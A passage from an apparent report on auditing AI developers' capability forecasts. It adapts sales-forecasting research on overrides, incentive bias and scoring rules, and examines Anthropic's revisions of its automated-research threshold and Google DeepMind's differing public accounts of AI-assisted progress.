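Doherty also argues that FVA cannot distinguish insight from luck. A marketing manager who raises a forecast because of a new slogan gets credit if sales rise, even if the real cause was the weather, so he says the method identifies only "lucky/unlucky tweaks". That is true of a single override, but a long record can make luck an unlikely explanation. In an example Doherty discusses from Gilliland's 2010 book, a consensus meeting made the forecast worse in 11 of 13 weeks. If the meeting were as likely to help as to harm, and the weeks were independent, it would make the forecast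 worse in 11 or more weeks only about 1% of the time.

An AI developer will rarely have even 13 independent results, so Doherty's objection has more force there than in sales. Baker's answer was to make people state the assumption behind each change and check it afterwards. If leadership cuts a forecast because it expects chips to arrive late, the auditor can find out within months whether they did. Vermorel preferred to add such information to the model as an input, so that analysts can test its effect on past data straight away. That works for chip deliveries, which have a history, but not for a researcher's hunch that a new training method will succeed, so the company still needs to record that kind of judgement.

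The two sides are closer than the debate suggests, because Gilliland himself cautions that differences may be due to chance. Doherty quotes him as writing that one period "is not enough to draw any valid conclusions". An auditor should therefore use early results from an AI developer only to decide where to look next. In the invented example, the auditor would ask to see leadership's reasons for all four cuts, but would not recommend taking away leadership's power to make such cuts.

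A step can also have a purpose other than accuracy, a difficulty that sales companies seldom face so sharply. In business, FVA is largely a way to save staff time, and Gilliland suggests moving people away from work that does not improve the forecast. A developer that makes a few dozen important projections a year would save almost no staff time that way. It also needs its leaders to approve the projections, because someone has to take responsibility for delaying a model or paying for safeguards, so a negative FVA would not justify removing the approval step.

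Leaders can approve a forecast without changing it. If the team expects 165 and the chief executive wants the company to prepare for 170, the register can record 165 as the forecast and 5 points as a safety margin. The auditor scores the 165 for accuracy and judges the margin by whether the safeguards were ready in time. A chief executive who believes the team is wrong can enter a separate forecast under their own name, which the company can also score.

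## Checking how people change the forecast

Forecast value added shows whether a person's changes helped, but only once the outcomes are known. An auditor who can't wait can examine the frequency, size and direction of the changes, and the reasons people give for them. Most of the evidence on harmful changes comes from sales companies, whose planners may override thousands of forecasts a year.

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with actual sales. Software produced the first forecast, and planners could then change it, "ostensibly" to allow for exceptional circumstances. Planners at a retailer changed about 8% of their forecasts, but planners at a food company changed about 91%, which is too many for the circumstances to have been exceptional.

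On average, the changes improved accuracy at three of the four companies. Large changes tended to help most, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. This is probably because a planner needs definite news, such as a lost contract, to halve a forecast, but can trim it by 3% on a hunch.

Fildes and colleagues also found that upward changes were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction. They took this as a sign of general optimism. In an earlier paper, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) reported that planners used good news about demand far less effectively than bad news.

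*Analysis of judgmental adjustments in the presence of promotions* (2013), a later field study by Trapero, Pedregal and colleagues, qualifies these results. It used weekly data from a manufacturer to test whether planners improve forecasts when the company runs a promotion. The planners' changes could improve on the basic forecast, but not consistently, and a statistical model that used data on past promotions had lower errors overall. Combining that model with the planners' judgement still helped. So part of the planners' apparent skill came from information that the company could have put into the model.

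At an AI developer, a change to a capability forecast can be welcome in either direction, whereas in sales it is usually the upward change that is welcome. A higher capability forecast may please investors, while a lower one may spare the company a delay or the cost of new safeguards. An auditor should therefore sort overrides by whether they raised or lowered the forecast, and also by whether the new forecast was more convenient for the person who changed it.

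### When an override is justified

Suppose a method forecasts an index value of 164 and the outcome is 168. Raising the forecast by less than 8 points would have reduced the error, and lowering it at all would have increased the error. In general, if *d* is the change that would have made the forecast exact and *a* is the change someone actually made, the squared error goes from *d*² to (*d* − *a*)². The change helps only if *a* has the same sign as *d* and is less than twice as large. So people who know whether the method's forecast is too high or too low can improve it even if they are quite imprecise about the amount.

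People who change the forecast have good reason to think they know better than the method if they have relevant information that it lacks. For example, managers may have approved a larger training run after the analyst collected the data, or a supplier may have warned that chips will arrive late.

Many overrides have weaker grounds. If scores normally scatter by 2 points around the trend and the latest model came in 1.5 points above it, a manager who raises the next forecast for "momentum" is probably reacting to noise. Another manager might add 4 points because the company will triple its computing power next year. But if computing power also tripled in each year that the analyst used to draw the trend line, the forecast already includes that growth, and the manager has counted it twice. Double counting also happens when an evaluation team adds 3 points for a larger training run and an executive,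 unaware of this, adds 3 more for the same run.

An override is least defensible when someone decides what the forecast should be and then looks for a reason to change it. For example, someone may need the forecast to stay below 170 until a product is out, and so look for a reason to lower it. The reason they write down may still be true, since a forecaster can nearly always find a real consideration on either side.

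### Tests an auditor can run

Suppose a developer's register holds 40 forecasts from the past two years, and people overrode 12 of them. That *frequency* of 30% means little by itself. If people overrode nearly every forecast, they would evidently not trust the method and should repair it. If they overrode none, an auditor should ask whether staff are changing the inputs before the method runs, for instance by leaving out a model with an inconvenient score.

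To judge *size*, the auditor compares each change with the method's usual error. If the method typically misses by 4 points, nobody will be able to tell whether half-point changes help. The sales evidence suggests that many of them don't, so the company could stop making them. But if the threshold is 170, a change from 170.2 to 169.7 may affect what the company does.

For *direction*, suppose 10 of the 12 overrides lowered the forecast. If cuts and increases were equally likely and independent, at least 10 cuts would occur about 1.9% of the time. This is grounds for suspecting bias but doesn't prove it, because people should mostly lower the forecasts of a method that tends to forecast too high. The auditor can check whether the method does so by comparing its forecasts with the outcomes known so far.

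*Lateness* is how soon before a decision or publication someone changed the forecast. A late override ought to be more accurate than an early one, because the person knows more by then. The auditor should look for new test results or other evidence that arrived between the original forecast and the change. If someone lowered a figure the evening before an approval meeting and no evidence had arrived for three weeks, the auditor should find out who had seen the original figure and what they said about it.

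The auditor can test the *stated reason* for a change without waiting for the outcome. The auditor removes the numbers from each entry and asks an independent expert whether the reason supports raising or lowering the forecast, and roughly by how much. "Longer training run" should lead the expert to expect a higher score. If the register shows that a manager used it to justify a cut, the manager needs to explain why. Vague reasons such as "management judgement" fail the test because the expert cannot tell whether they support a higher or lower forecast.

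The last test is for *clusters just below a threshold*. Suppose the method put ten forecasts within 3 points of a threshold of 170, five on each side. Overrides then moved four forecasts from above 170 to below it and none the other way, leaving nine below and one above. If crossings in either direction were equally likely, all four would be downward one time in 16, so this alone is weak evidence. The evidence is stronger if all four ended up at 169, because a manager who thought the forecasts were too high would sometimes have cut them further.

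Published figures are not enough to show how people changed a forecast. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions successive estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic of at least 1.5 times, about 1.7 times and about 1.9 times. All three are below the factor of 2 in the company's threshold. Steadily accelerating progress would produce such a series, and so would a habit of rounding down. The estimates may also measure different things. To tell these explanations apart, an auditor would need each estimate as it was before anyone edited it.

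### Overrides that leave the number alone

All these tests apply only when somebody changed a number. That is the easiest kind of override to find because a register shows both figures. People at an AI company can also change a forecast's result by going back to colleagues, editing the published text or redefining the threshold.

Anthropic surveyed 16 staff in February and then followed up with five whose answers had implied more danger, which is an example of *re-asking*. An auditor can look for one-sided follow-ups by checking the first answers of everyone who received further questions.

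*Rewording the published summary* can change what the public believes without changing any internal figure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI was accelerating its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2", and was less certain in the private version.

An auditor could measure the effect of such an edit by showing the public wording to one group of readers and the private wording to another, and asking both how likely it is that the factor has reached 2. If the answers average 10% for the public wording and 40% for the private one, the edit has lowered the apparent probability by 30 percentage points. Rewording is also harder to notice than redaction. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to disclosing the existence of every redaction in a public Risk Report, but readers can't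 see where a sentence has been softened.

### How Anthropic's threshold changed

If a company's threshold is 170 and it forecasts 171, it can stay below the threshold by cutting the forecast to 169 or raising the threshold to 172. When the threshold is defined in words, the company can move it by editing a sentence. Anthropic has edited its threshold for automated research several times in 2026 and published its reasons, so outsiders can follow the changes closely.

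Before 2026, Anthropic had two thresholds of this kind. The lower one covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one covered models that could dramatically accelerate progress. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced both thresholds with the single rule about compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one.

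In his commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the new threshold a high bar and wanted another between it and Opus 4.6's abilities. He also objected that Anthropic could change the policy's contents at any time, leaving outsiders to rely on trust. Anthropic concedes in the policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible, but it had not added one for automated research by version 3.4.

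In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) added a second way to cross the threshold, which is met if models become able to replace the company's entire research staff. It also replaced the fixed 2018–2024 baseline with a hypothetical one, the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Versions 3.2 and 3.3 dealt with other matters. In July, version 3.4 restored the 2018–2024 baseline alongside the hypothetical one.

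To see the effect of these changes, suppose a capability index rose by an average of 6 points a year in 2018–2024, and by 8 points a year in the fastest later period without much help from AI. Suppose also that it would now rise by 5 points a year without AI tools.

| Version and date | Baseline that progress must double | Points a year needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 24 February | Average progress in 2018–2024 | 12 |
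| 3.1, 2 April | Progress expected now without significant help from AI | 10 |
| 3.4, 8 July | Both that figure and the fastest extended progress without such help | 16 |

If the index actually rises by 13 points a year, the company has crossed the threshold under the February and April wordings but not under July's. With other figures, the April wording could be stricter than February's. The July wording can never be easier to meet than April's, because it keeps April's condition and adds another. It also requires that a continuing trend seem "likely" to lead to even greater acceleration, where April's wording required only that it "could lead" to it.

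On its website, Anthropic presented the April change as a clarification that AI had to double progress rather than researchers' productivity. It said the change did not "significantly change the substance of the policy" and did not mention the new baseline. Anthropic was franker in the policy's changelog, which describes "some substantive changes" meant to better reflect its underlying intent.

Anthropic's reason for the July change is that AI's help may only offset a slowdown from other causes. This reason is sensible for a threshold meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement (AI that speeds up its own development), and it supports both the historical baseline and the stricter wording about the future.

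The timing is more awkward, because the new wording took effect on 8 July, a week before the 15 July cutoff for the models covered in the August Risk Report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the new wording "harder to parse but fine" but objected to the practice of changing thresholds. He expects developers to modify a threshold if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and he wants a much higher bar for changing rules, especially in response to a pending event. He would honour a threshold even when the crossing "should not count", because such commitments are meant to settle the response in advance.

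Others doubted that Anthropic's models were below even the July threshold. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That week Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had no part in METR's investigation and had not seen the unredacted evidence, concluded from the policy and METR's public findings that the company seemed to have met it already.

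Anthropic made the threshold harder to cross one week before the date on which it judged its models. This doesn't establish that Anthropic narrowed the threshold to avoid crossing it, and the company published every version. But outsiders cannot tell whether those models would have crossed the threshold under the April wording. An auditor could find out by asking for the July evidence and applying both wordings to it. The auditor should also ask who proposed the change, when, and which estimates of acceleration they had seen by then.

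### Controls in proportion to the change

Each override needs a written reason, which can be two or three sentences long. It should state what the person knows, how they know it, why the method does not already include it, and how they converted it into points. The invented developer had 12 overrides in two years, so even an hour of paperwork for each would take less than one working day a year.

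A second approver is worthwhile when the change affects a decision. A half-point change far from any threshold needs only an entry in the register. If the change moves a forecast below a threshold or postpones a safeguard, somebody who does not report to the person making it should agree before it takes effect. A change that makes a danger look closer should take effect at once and be reviewed afterwards, because waiting for approval could delay the security team. The company should apply this asymmetry only to its actions and still treat both kinds of change alike in the register, or the forecasts will drift upwards.

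Anthropic's policy already requires a second approver for definitions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But the same two executives make the final decision on a Risk Report, including whether a model has crossed the threshold. They normally inform the board and the trust afterwards, and need their approval only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risks other developers already create. An independent approver would be most useful when a report finds that a model is just below a threshold.

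*Preserving the earlier figure* is simple for numbers. For surveys, it means keeping everyone's first answers, and for published text, keeping the private draft beside the public one. Anthropic has a partial safeguard against softened wording, since at least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. Before July, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to receive the full report. Anthropic said it narrowed access because some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company, but fewer people can now notice if the public version has softer wording.

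Anthropic keeps old versions of its definitions online, some with a marked comparison. It could also report, in at least two Risk Reports after any change, whether its models would have crossed the threshold under the previous wording. The company could still correct a bad definition, but readers would see at once whether the correction had changed the result.

Finally, each override needs a *later score*. Suppose a manager made four changes, of −4, −2, +3 and +5 points, when the changes that would have made the forecasts exact were −3, −1, −1 and +2. The two cuts reduced the average error from 2 points to 1, while the two increases raised it from 1.5 to 3.5. The company can also estimate how much of each change to accept:

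share to accept = sum of (*a* × *d*) ÷ sum of *a*²

The result is 0.7 for the manager's cuts and about 0.2 for the increases. Four cases are far too few to rely on, but the calculation lets a company use what a person knows while correcting for their habit of exaggerating it. Fildes and colleagues also developed statistical models to remove the biases they found in planners' changes.

When the company changes a definition, there is no forecast error to score, but it can record the dates on which its models met the old and new wordings and list the safeguards that started later because of the change. Anthropic already plans to commission a roughly annual outside review of its compliance with the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could check these records without deciding which wording was better.

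## Finding distortions caused by incentives

An override leaves two figures in the register for an auditor to compare. But an analyst who expects trouble for reporting a high number may lower it before entering it, so the register shows no override. To find this kind of distortion, an auditor has to ask what each forecaster stands to gain or lose.

### How unequal penalties bend a forecast

Suppose an analyst must give a single figure for how many times faster AI will make a company's research next year. Each unit by which the figure is too low costs the analyst *c_u*, in criticism or lost bonus, and each unit by which it is too high costs *c_o*. Raising the figure slightly saves c_u if the outcome lies above it and costs c_o if the outcome lies below it. The analyst's expected cost is lowest where the two effects balance:

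c_u × P(outcome above the figure) = c_o × P(outcome below the figure)

The two probabilities add up to 1, so this means:

P(outcome below the figure) = c_u ÷ (c_u + c_o)

The value that satisfies this equation is called the c_u ÷ (c_u + c_o) *quantile* of the analyst's belief. If the two penalties are equal, it is the median.

Suppose the analyst's belief is a normal curve centred on 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that over-forecasting is penalised three times as heavily as under-forecasting. The best report is the 25% quantile, which is 2.0 − 0.674 × 0.5, or about 1.66. Reporting this instead of 2.0 cuts the analyst's expected penalty by about a fifth. The analyst has not lied, because nobody specified which point in the range to report. But a manager who assumes a curve with the same spread centred on 1.66 will put the chance of a doubling at 25%, when the analyst puts it at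 50%.

A security engineer with the same belief might face the opposite penalties. If under-forecasting is penalized five times as heavily as over-forecasting, the engineer's best report is about 2.48. The two colleagues' reports would then differ by 0.8 only because they answer to different people.

The distortion grows with uncertainty. The analyst would report 1.33 with a standard deviation of 1.0, and 1.83 with a standard deviation of 0.25. So as the date approaches and the uncertainty shrinks, the analyst's reports will rise even if the central belief stays the same. Real acceleration can produce the same series of upward revisions. An auditor can distinguish the two causes only if the company has recorded a median and a range for each forecast.

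An auditor with enough outcomes can also use them to estimate the forecasters' incentives. If 15 of 20 independent outcomes came in above the forecasts, the forecasters behaved as if over-forecasting were penalized about three times as heavily as under-forecasting. If the forecasts were true medians, 15 or more of the 20 outcomes would come in above them only about 2% of the time.

### Evidence from companies

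John Mello has studied these pressures in sales forecasting for two decades. *The Impact of Corporate Culture on Sales Forecasting* (Mello, 2005) used forecasting audits at six companies and interviews with their forecasters to identify which corporate values help forecasting and which undermine it. *The Impact of Sales Forecast Game Playing on Supply Chains* (Mello, 2009) described "game playing", the deliberate manipulation of a forecasting process to benefit a person, a group or the company.

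SAS's *Gaming the forecast* (2014) lists Mello's seven forecasting games. In *hedging*, staff overestimate sales to secure extra stock or factory capacity. In *sandbagging*, they underestimate sales to keep expectations low. *Enforcing* keeps the forecast in line with the company's targets, *filtering* cuts it to match the supply available, and *withholding* means not sharing current sales information. *Spinning* adjusts the forecast to get the best reaction from colleagues. *Second guessing* means changing a forecast on instinct, which need not involve self-interest.

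If safeguards will not be ready until December, staff at an AI developer may forecast that no model will need them sooner, which is a worrying equivalent of filtering.

People in the same company can have opposite reasons to distort a forecast. Gilliland's *What Management Must Know About Forecasting* describes sales representatives who forecast low when managers are setting quotas, and product managers who forecast high enough to get a new product approved. SAS's *Paul Goodwin on misbehaving forecasting agents* (2016) describes a marketing department that deliberately forecast low to impress senior managers by regularly beating its own figures.

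These accounts show that the games exist but not how much incentives contribute to them. Scheele (2017) comes closer to showing this with a company trial and laboratory experiments in *Designing Incentive Systems for Truthful Forecast Information Sharing Within a Firm*. The work extends a paper she wrote with Ulrich Thonemann and Marco Slikker.

The company was a large European drug maker whose product managers forecast demand three months ahead. Their bonus depended partly on revenue and market share, but not on accuracy. High forecasts led to more stock, which protected their sales. In a pilot in one country, the company linked 6% of their variable pay to forecast accuracy. Variable pay was 12% of salary, so about 0.7% of salary was at stake. The share of forecasts that were too high still fell from 68.6% to 55.4% for consumer products and from 58.0% to 52.6% for prescription medicines.

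One manager thought the money mattered less than having to discuss the results with a superior, since "nobody likes to present an objective that he did not meet". The trial had no control group, so other changes at the company may have contributed.

In the main laboratory experiment, 32 pairs of players took part, with one player in each pair acting as a sales department and the other as an operations department. The sales player knew more about demand and sent a forecast to the operations player, who decided how much to order. Sales players earned a bonus for each unit sold and, in most versions, paid a penalty for each unit of forecast error. The table compares the average distortion of their forecasts with the distortion predicted for players who care only about money.

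| Penalty per unit too high / too low | Predicted distortion | Actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| None | Forecasts carry no information | +40.7 units |
| 7 / 7 | +44.0 | +6.9 |
| 10 / 10 | +20.2 | +3.9 |
| 6 / 4 | +38.4 | +1.2 |
| 10 / 0 | 0 | −16.7 |

The quantile rule is a special case of Scheele's model in which the forecaster considers only the penalties and does not mind lying. Most of her players were more honest than the rule implies. The model fitted their behaviour best under the assumption that they disliked lying and were affected more by a penalty than by a bonus of the same size. An auditor should therefore expect real forecasters to distort their figures less than the rule implies, and small differences between the penalties may have no effect.

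The last row of the table shows that a penalty that would have made purely selfish players truthful led real players to forecast well below the truth. Scheele, who did the research at the University of Cologne, concludes that the best bonus schemes penalise over-forecasting more heavily, but this applies to sales staff who already have a reason to forecast high. In a team that already has a reason to forecast low, the same scheme would make the distortion worse.

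Removing a bonus may leave much of the bias in place, because pay is only part of the problem. In the laboratory experiment described in *Coordinating judgmental forecasting*, players distorted their forecasts by 8% just because they were assigned the role of a particular department. Incentives tied to the role raised the distortion to 14%.

### Misrepresentation, optimism or selection

The best-known claim that forecasters deceive comes from the study of large construction projects. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Nearly nine in ten cost more than estimated, and actual costs averaged 28% above the estimates. Estimates had not improved in 70 years. If the errors were honest, overestimates should be about as common as underestimates, and the errors should shrink as people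 learn from them. The researchers therefore concluded that promoters had understated costs to get their projects approved, which Flyvbjerg calls *strategic misrepresentation*.

Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui objected in 2018 that the comparison begins with early budgets, before engineers have settled the design, so part of each "overrun" is the cost of building something different. Another explanation is sincere optimism. In McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’*, Dan Lovallo, who studies strategic decisions, recommends correcting optimism with statistics from comparable past cases. Flyvbjerg later treated optimism and misrepresentation as separate causes and recommended much the same remedy for both.

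Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau made a subtler objection in *Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls* (2013). Even if every estimate is unbiased, the approved projects will tend to be those whose estimates were too favourable. This could easily happen at an AI developer. Suppose researchers propose ten training methods, each of which would really add 10 index points, and their honest estimates scatter around 10 with a standard deviation of 3. If the company picks the method with the highest estimate, that estimate will be about 14.6 on average, so the method will fall about 4.6 points short on average although nobody exaggerated.

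Selection, optimism and deliberate misrepresentation produce different patterns in the forecasts. Selection affects the forecasts for chosen projects but not those for rejected ones, so the auditor needs the rejected proposals too. An optimist should give every audience the same overly favorable forecast, while someone who misrepresents a forecast for gain has reason to tailor it to the audience.

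### The pressures inside an AI company

The table lists where such tailoring might occur. It is a hypothesis about what each audience or decision rewards, and nobody has tested it systematically at an AI developer.

| Audience or decision | Projection it may reward | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | High | Faster progress supports a higher valuation |
| Recruits | High | Researchers want to join the company that will lead |
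| Chip and data-centre planning | High | The team that expects the most progress gets the most computing |
| Security budget | High | A danger that looks close justifies more staff |
| Product launch | Low | A model below a threshold needs fewer safeguards |
| Managers' own targets | Low | A low forecast is easier to beat |
| Regulators | Low or high | A low figure may avoid scrutiny, and a high one may bring rules that burden smaller rivals |

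Some evidence suggests that investors reward the prospect of rapid progress. According to 商傳媒's *Google 7週連發4款模型 主管揭密靠AI自我迭代突破* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the start-up Recursive, which works on recursive self-improvement, raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. But investors may have been paying for its staff or early results, so the deal doesn't show that a bold projection raised the company's valuation.

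AI companies' recent behaviour does not fit well with the simplest version of the hypothesis, that they boast to investors and reassure governments. cnBeta's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes a public essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower frontier development and wrote that progress had clearly sped up since the summer, partly because AI was doing more of the work of developing its successors. OpenAI publicly agreed with him. A company that wanted regulators to expect little progress would be unlikely to say this.

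Critics quoted in the same report suspect a different motive. Alarming projections might protect large companies' lead by encouraging strict rules, which these companies can afford to follow more easily than small competitors and open-source projects can. This is possible, but if both high and low statements to regulators count as self-interested, no statement could count against the hypothesis. Before looking at the figures, an auditor should therefore write down whether they expect each audience to reward high or low projections.

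虎嗅网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, accuses AI leaders of promising investors a messiah while warning Congress about Lucifer. The tone does differ. On 30 November, for example, Amodei proposed that Congress require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained breakthrough model to develop the next one. But both messages imply rapid progress, so they could reflect the same forecast, with investors hearing mainly about the benefits and Congress about the dangers.

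### Comparing projections for different audiences

The main test for tailoring is to compare what a company told different audiences on the same date. In the blog post on Mello's games, Gilliland jokingly advises sales staff to send high forecasts to the supply planners and make sure that their own managers, who set the quotas, see only low ones. Each forecast may look plausible by itself, but comparing them makes the manipulation obvious.

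The auditor picks a past date at random, so that staff cannot tidy up the documents in advance. The auditor then collects every projection in use on that day from board papers, investor presentations, chip orders, security schedules, safety reports and recruiting material, and converts them all to the same quantity. For example, "We will cross the threshold in late 2027" and "we expect 168 by March" are hard to compare until the auditor converts both to an index score for the same date.

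Suppose that the register's forecast for 1 March 2027 has a median of 172 and an 80% range of 166 to 178, and that the company's capability threshold is 170. The auditor finds three other figures for that date:

| Document | Figure | Chance of a lower outcome, according to the register | Penalties that would produce the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor presentation | 177 | 86% | Under-forecasting costs 6 times as much |
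| Chip plan | 176 | 80% | Under-forecasting costs 4 times as much |
| Safety report | 168 | 20% | Over-forecasting costs 4 times as much |

All three figures lie within the register's range, and the quantile rule could produce each of them from the same honest belief. But investors would conclude that the model will pass the threshold comfortably, while readers of the safety report would conclude that it will stay below. The chip plan's figure may be the easiest to defend, because running out of computing can cost more than having too much. The safety report's is the hardest, because its readers most need protection from an underestimate.

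Next, the auditor has to rule out innocent explanations for differences between the documents. One document might include an unreleased model that another leaves out, or assume that chips will arrive on time. A planner may have added a safety margin and recorded it. Securities law may lead lawyers to mention developments that the company considers unlikely. If nobody can explain the gap, the auditor should ask who prepared each document and whether that person had seen the register.

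A difference between the investor figure and the safety figure on a single date proves little. If the investor figure is higher on all six of six well-separated dates, chance alone would produce that pattern only once in 64 times, assuming that either figure was equally likely to be higher. The pattern would then need an explanation, but it would not show that anyone meant to mislead. Two departments might use different methods, as in the "islands of analysis" that auditors find at manufacturers.

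Agreement between the documents doesn't prove that they are accurate either. Strategic Finance's *Demand Forecasts in Organizational Planning* cites research in which poor internal forecasts made companies' public earnings guidance less accurate. An AI developer can likewise give every audience the same mistaken figure.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Outsiders can attempt a rough version of the test with public statements. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) says that in October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. The company's internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate, but its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

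On 29 November, the *Financial Times* published an interview with the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that he credited it with the faster launch schedule but did not claim that the process runs on its own. Google had released four Gemini 4 models by 18 November, starting with Argon.

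The two accounts seem to conflict, and the difference fits the hypothesis that a company makes bolder claims when its readers include investors. But there are at least four ways both accounts could be true.

First, they may describe different quantities. Capability could rise by 12 points a year whether a company releases one model that is 12 points better or four that are each 3 points better than the last. Releasing four would speed up the launch schedule but not the rate of progress.

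The two claims may also use different comparisons. "No speed-up" compares today's pace with the past, while "a major factor" compares it with what would have happened without AI. If progress would otherwise have slowed, AI could be essential to keeping it steady. Anthropic gave the same reason in July for adding a historical baseline to its threshold.

Claims about recursive self-improvement also depend on how the term is defined. Kavukcuoglu was using it in a modest sense, to describe AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. 虎嗅网 reports that AI completed 91.3% of DeepMind's code changes as of September, but only 11.9% of the requests to merge code were "fully autonomous", meaning they took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. Someone could cite the first figure as evidence of self-improvement and the second as evidence against it. Neither figure measures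 the pace of progress. If writing code takes a fifth of the time needed to produce a model, even instant coding would make the whole process only 1.25 times as fast.

Finally, the situation may have changed. Three of the four models came out after Argon, and AI may have contributed more to them.

The two explanations of Argon are harder to reconcile. In October the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to computing and organisation, but in the November account, self-improvement was the reason for a run of models that includes Argon. AI could have been one of several causes, but then the October explanation left out a cause that the head of the lab considered major. A change of management could also explain the faster releases. According to 商傳媒, Kavukcuoglu took charge of Gemini's development after a reshuffle in August, shortly before the faster releases began.

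An auditor inside the company could probably settle the matter by extending October's trend line to include the later models and asking for any internal analysis, written before October, of why Argon did so well. If staff gave AI a large share of the credit in that analysis, the October account was incomplete. If they gave it little or none, the November claim needs new evidence from the later models. It would also be useful to compare Anthropic's November securities filing with its earlier Risk Report.

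### Separating forecasters from those who gain

The most direct remedy is to take the forecast away from people who benefit from a particular answer. In *Managing Functional Biases in Organizational Forecasts*, Oliva and Watson (2009) studied a consumer electronics company that tried this by creating an independent group to manage the forecasting process, which they distinguish from making the forecasts directly. They also distinguish *intentional* bias, which comes from incentives and internal power, from *unintentional* bias, which comes from missing information or poor procedures.

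INSEAD Knowledge's *Making the Crowd Wiser* explains how it worked at the company, which it calls "Leitax". Sales, operations and finance had each made their own forecast, with different assumptions hidden in their spreadsheets. Under the new process, the departments put their information into a common folder and each made a forecast from it. The independent group combined the three forecasts and gave more weight to departments that had been accurate in the past, so a department that exaggerated would lose influence. Forecast accuracy rose from 58% to 85%, and the company cut its inventory from $55 million to $23 million.

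The Leitax study had no comparison group, and the company changed its information sharing, procedures and incentives at once, so the improvement can't be credited to independence alone. A department could also put false information into the folder to mislead the others, so the group had to check the data. Oliva and Watson warn that a new system will generate new biases. In *Coordinating judgmental forecasting*, weighting by past accuracy only halved the distortion.

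An AI developer could set up a similar group, reporting to the board instead of to the executives who launch products. The group would collect separate projections from research, infrastructure and security staff. It should probably weight them equally at first, because so few outcomes are known that weights based on past accuracy would be unreliable for years. Reporting to the board would not fully remove the incentive to distort forecasts at a company that pays its staff partly in shares, since the forecasters would still gain if the share price rose. Outside forecasters, or fixed pay for the group, would deal with that problem better.

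### Rewards for accuracy

Another approach is to pay forecasters according to a *proper scoring rule*, which gives them their best expected score when they report the probabilities they believe. The Brier score is one such rule, but it guarantees honesty only if the forecaster has nothing else at stake.

Suppose a forecaster believes that a doubling of progress has probability *b* but reports *p*. The company deducts *S* dollars times the squared error from the forecaster's bonus. Meanwhile, a high report could delay a product and cost the forecaster up to *G* dollars, in proportion to p. The expected loss is:

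S × [b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p²] + G × p

It is lowest when p = b − G ÷ 2S. If b is 50%, S is $10,000 and G is $4,000, the forecaster reports 30%. Raising S to $100,000 brings the report up to 48%. But if S stays at $10,000 and the forecaster also stands to lose $10,000 from a high report, the forecaster does best by reporting zero. A small accuracy bonus helped at the drug company, but the players' dislike of lying and of awkward meetings may explain much of the improvement. A similar bonus might do little to offset the incentive created by a large shareholding.

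According to *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2023), proper scoring rules encourage truthful reports if everyone is paid based on their score, but not if only the best forecaster wins a prize. For example, if ten people honestly report 60%, an eleventh who reports 100% will win outright whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. An annual prize for the company's best forecaster would therefore encourage extreme forecasts.

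Some sales bonus schemes would be dangerous for AI developers to copy. Scheele describes one, published by Jacob Gonik in 1978, that bases a salesperson's bonus partly on their own forecast but still pays more for higher sales. The equivalent at an AI developer would pay staff more for a more capable model, including one that crosses a threshold. A company also shouldn't pay people for accurate forecasts of outcomes they can control, because they could delay a test or add computing power to make a forecast come true.

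Forecasts can be biased because forecasters lack skill, even when rewards for accuracy are well designed. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, collected sales forecasts from more than 6,000 US firms and rewarded accuracy, but still found bias, predictable errors and overconfidence, particularly among smaller firms. An auditor who finds a biased forecast should therefore not assume that someone had a motive to distort it.

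An easier measure is to ask forecasters for more detail. The American Accounting Association's *The Folly of Forecasting* summarises a study of manufacturing in which forecasters who split their forecasts into specific sources of demand were more accurate and less prone to optimistic bias. An AI developer could ask for separate figures for computing, algorithmic efficiency and the contribution of AI tools. An analyst who wants a lower total would then have to lower at least one of these figures, which an auditor can compare with chip orders or experimental results.

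### Anonymous forecasts

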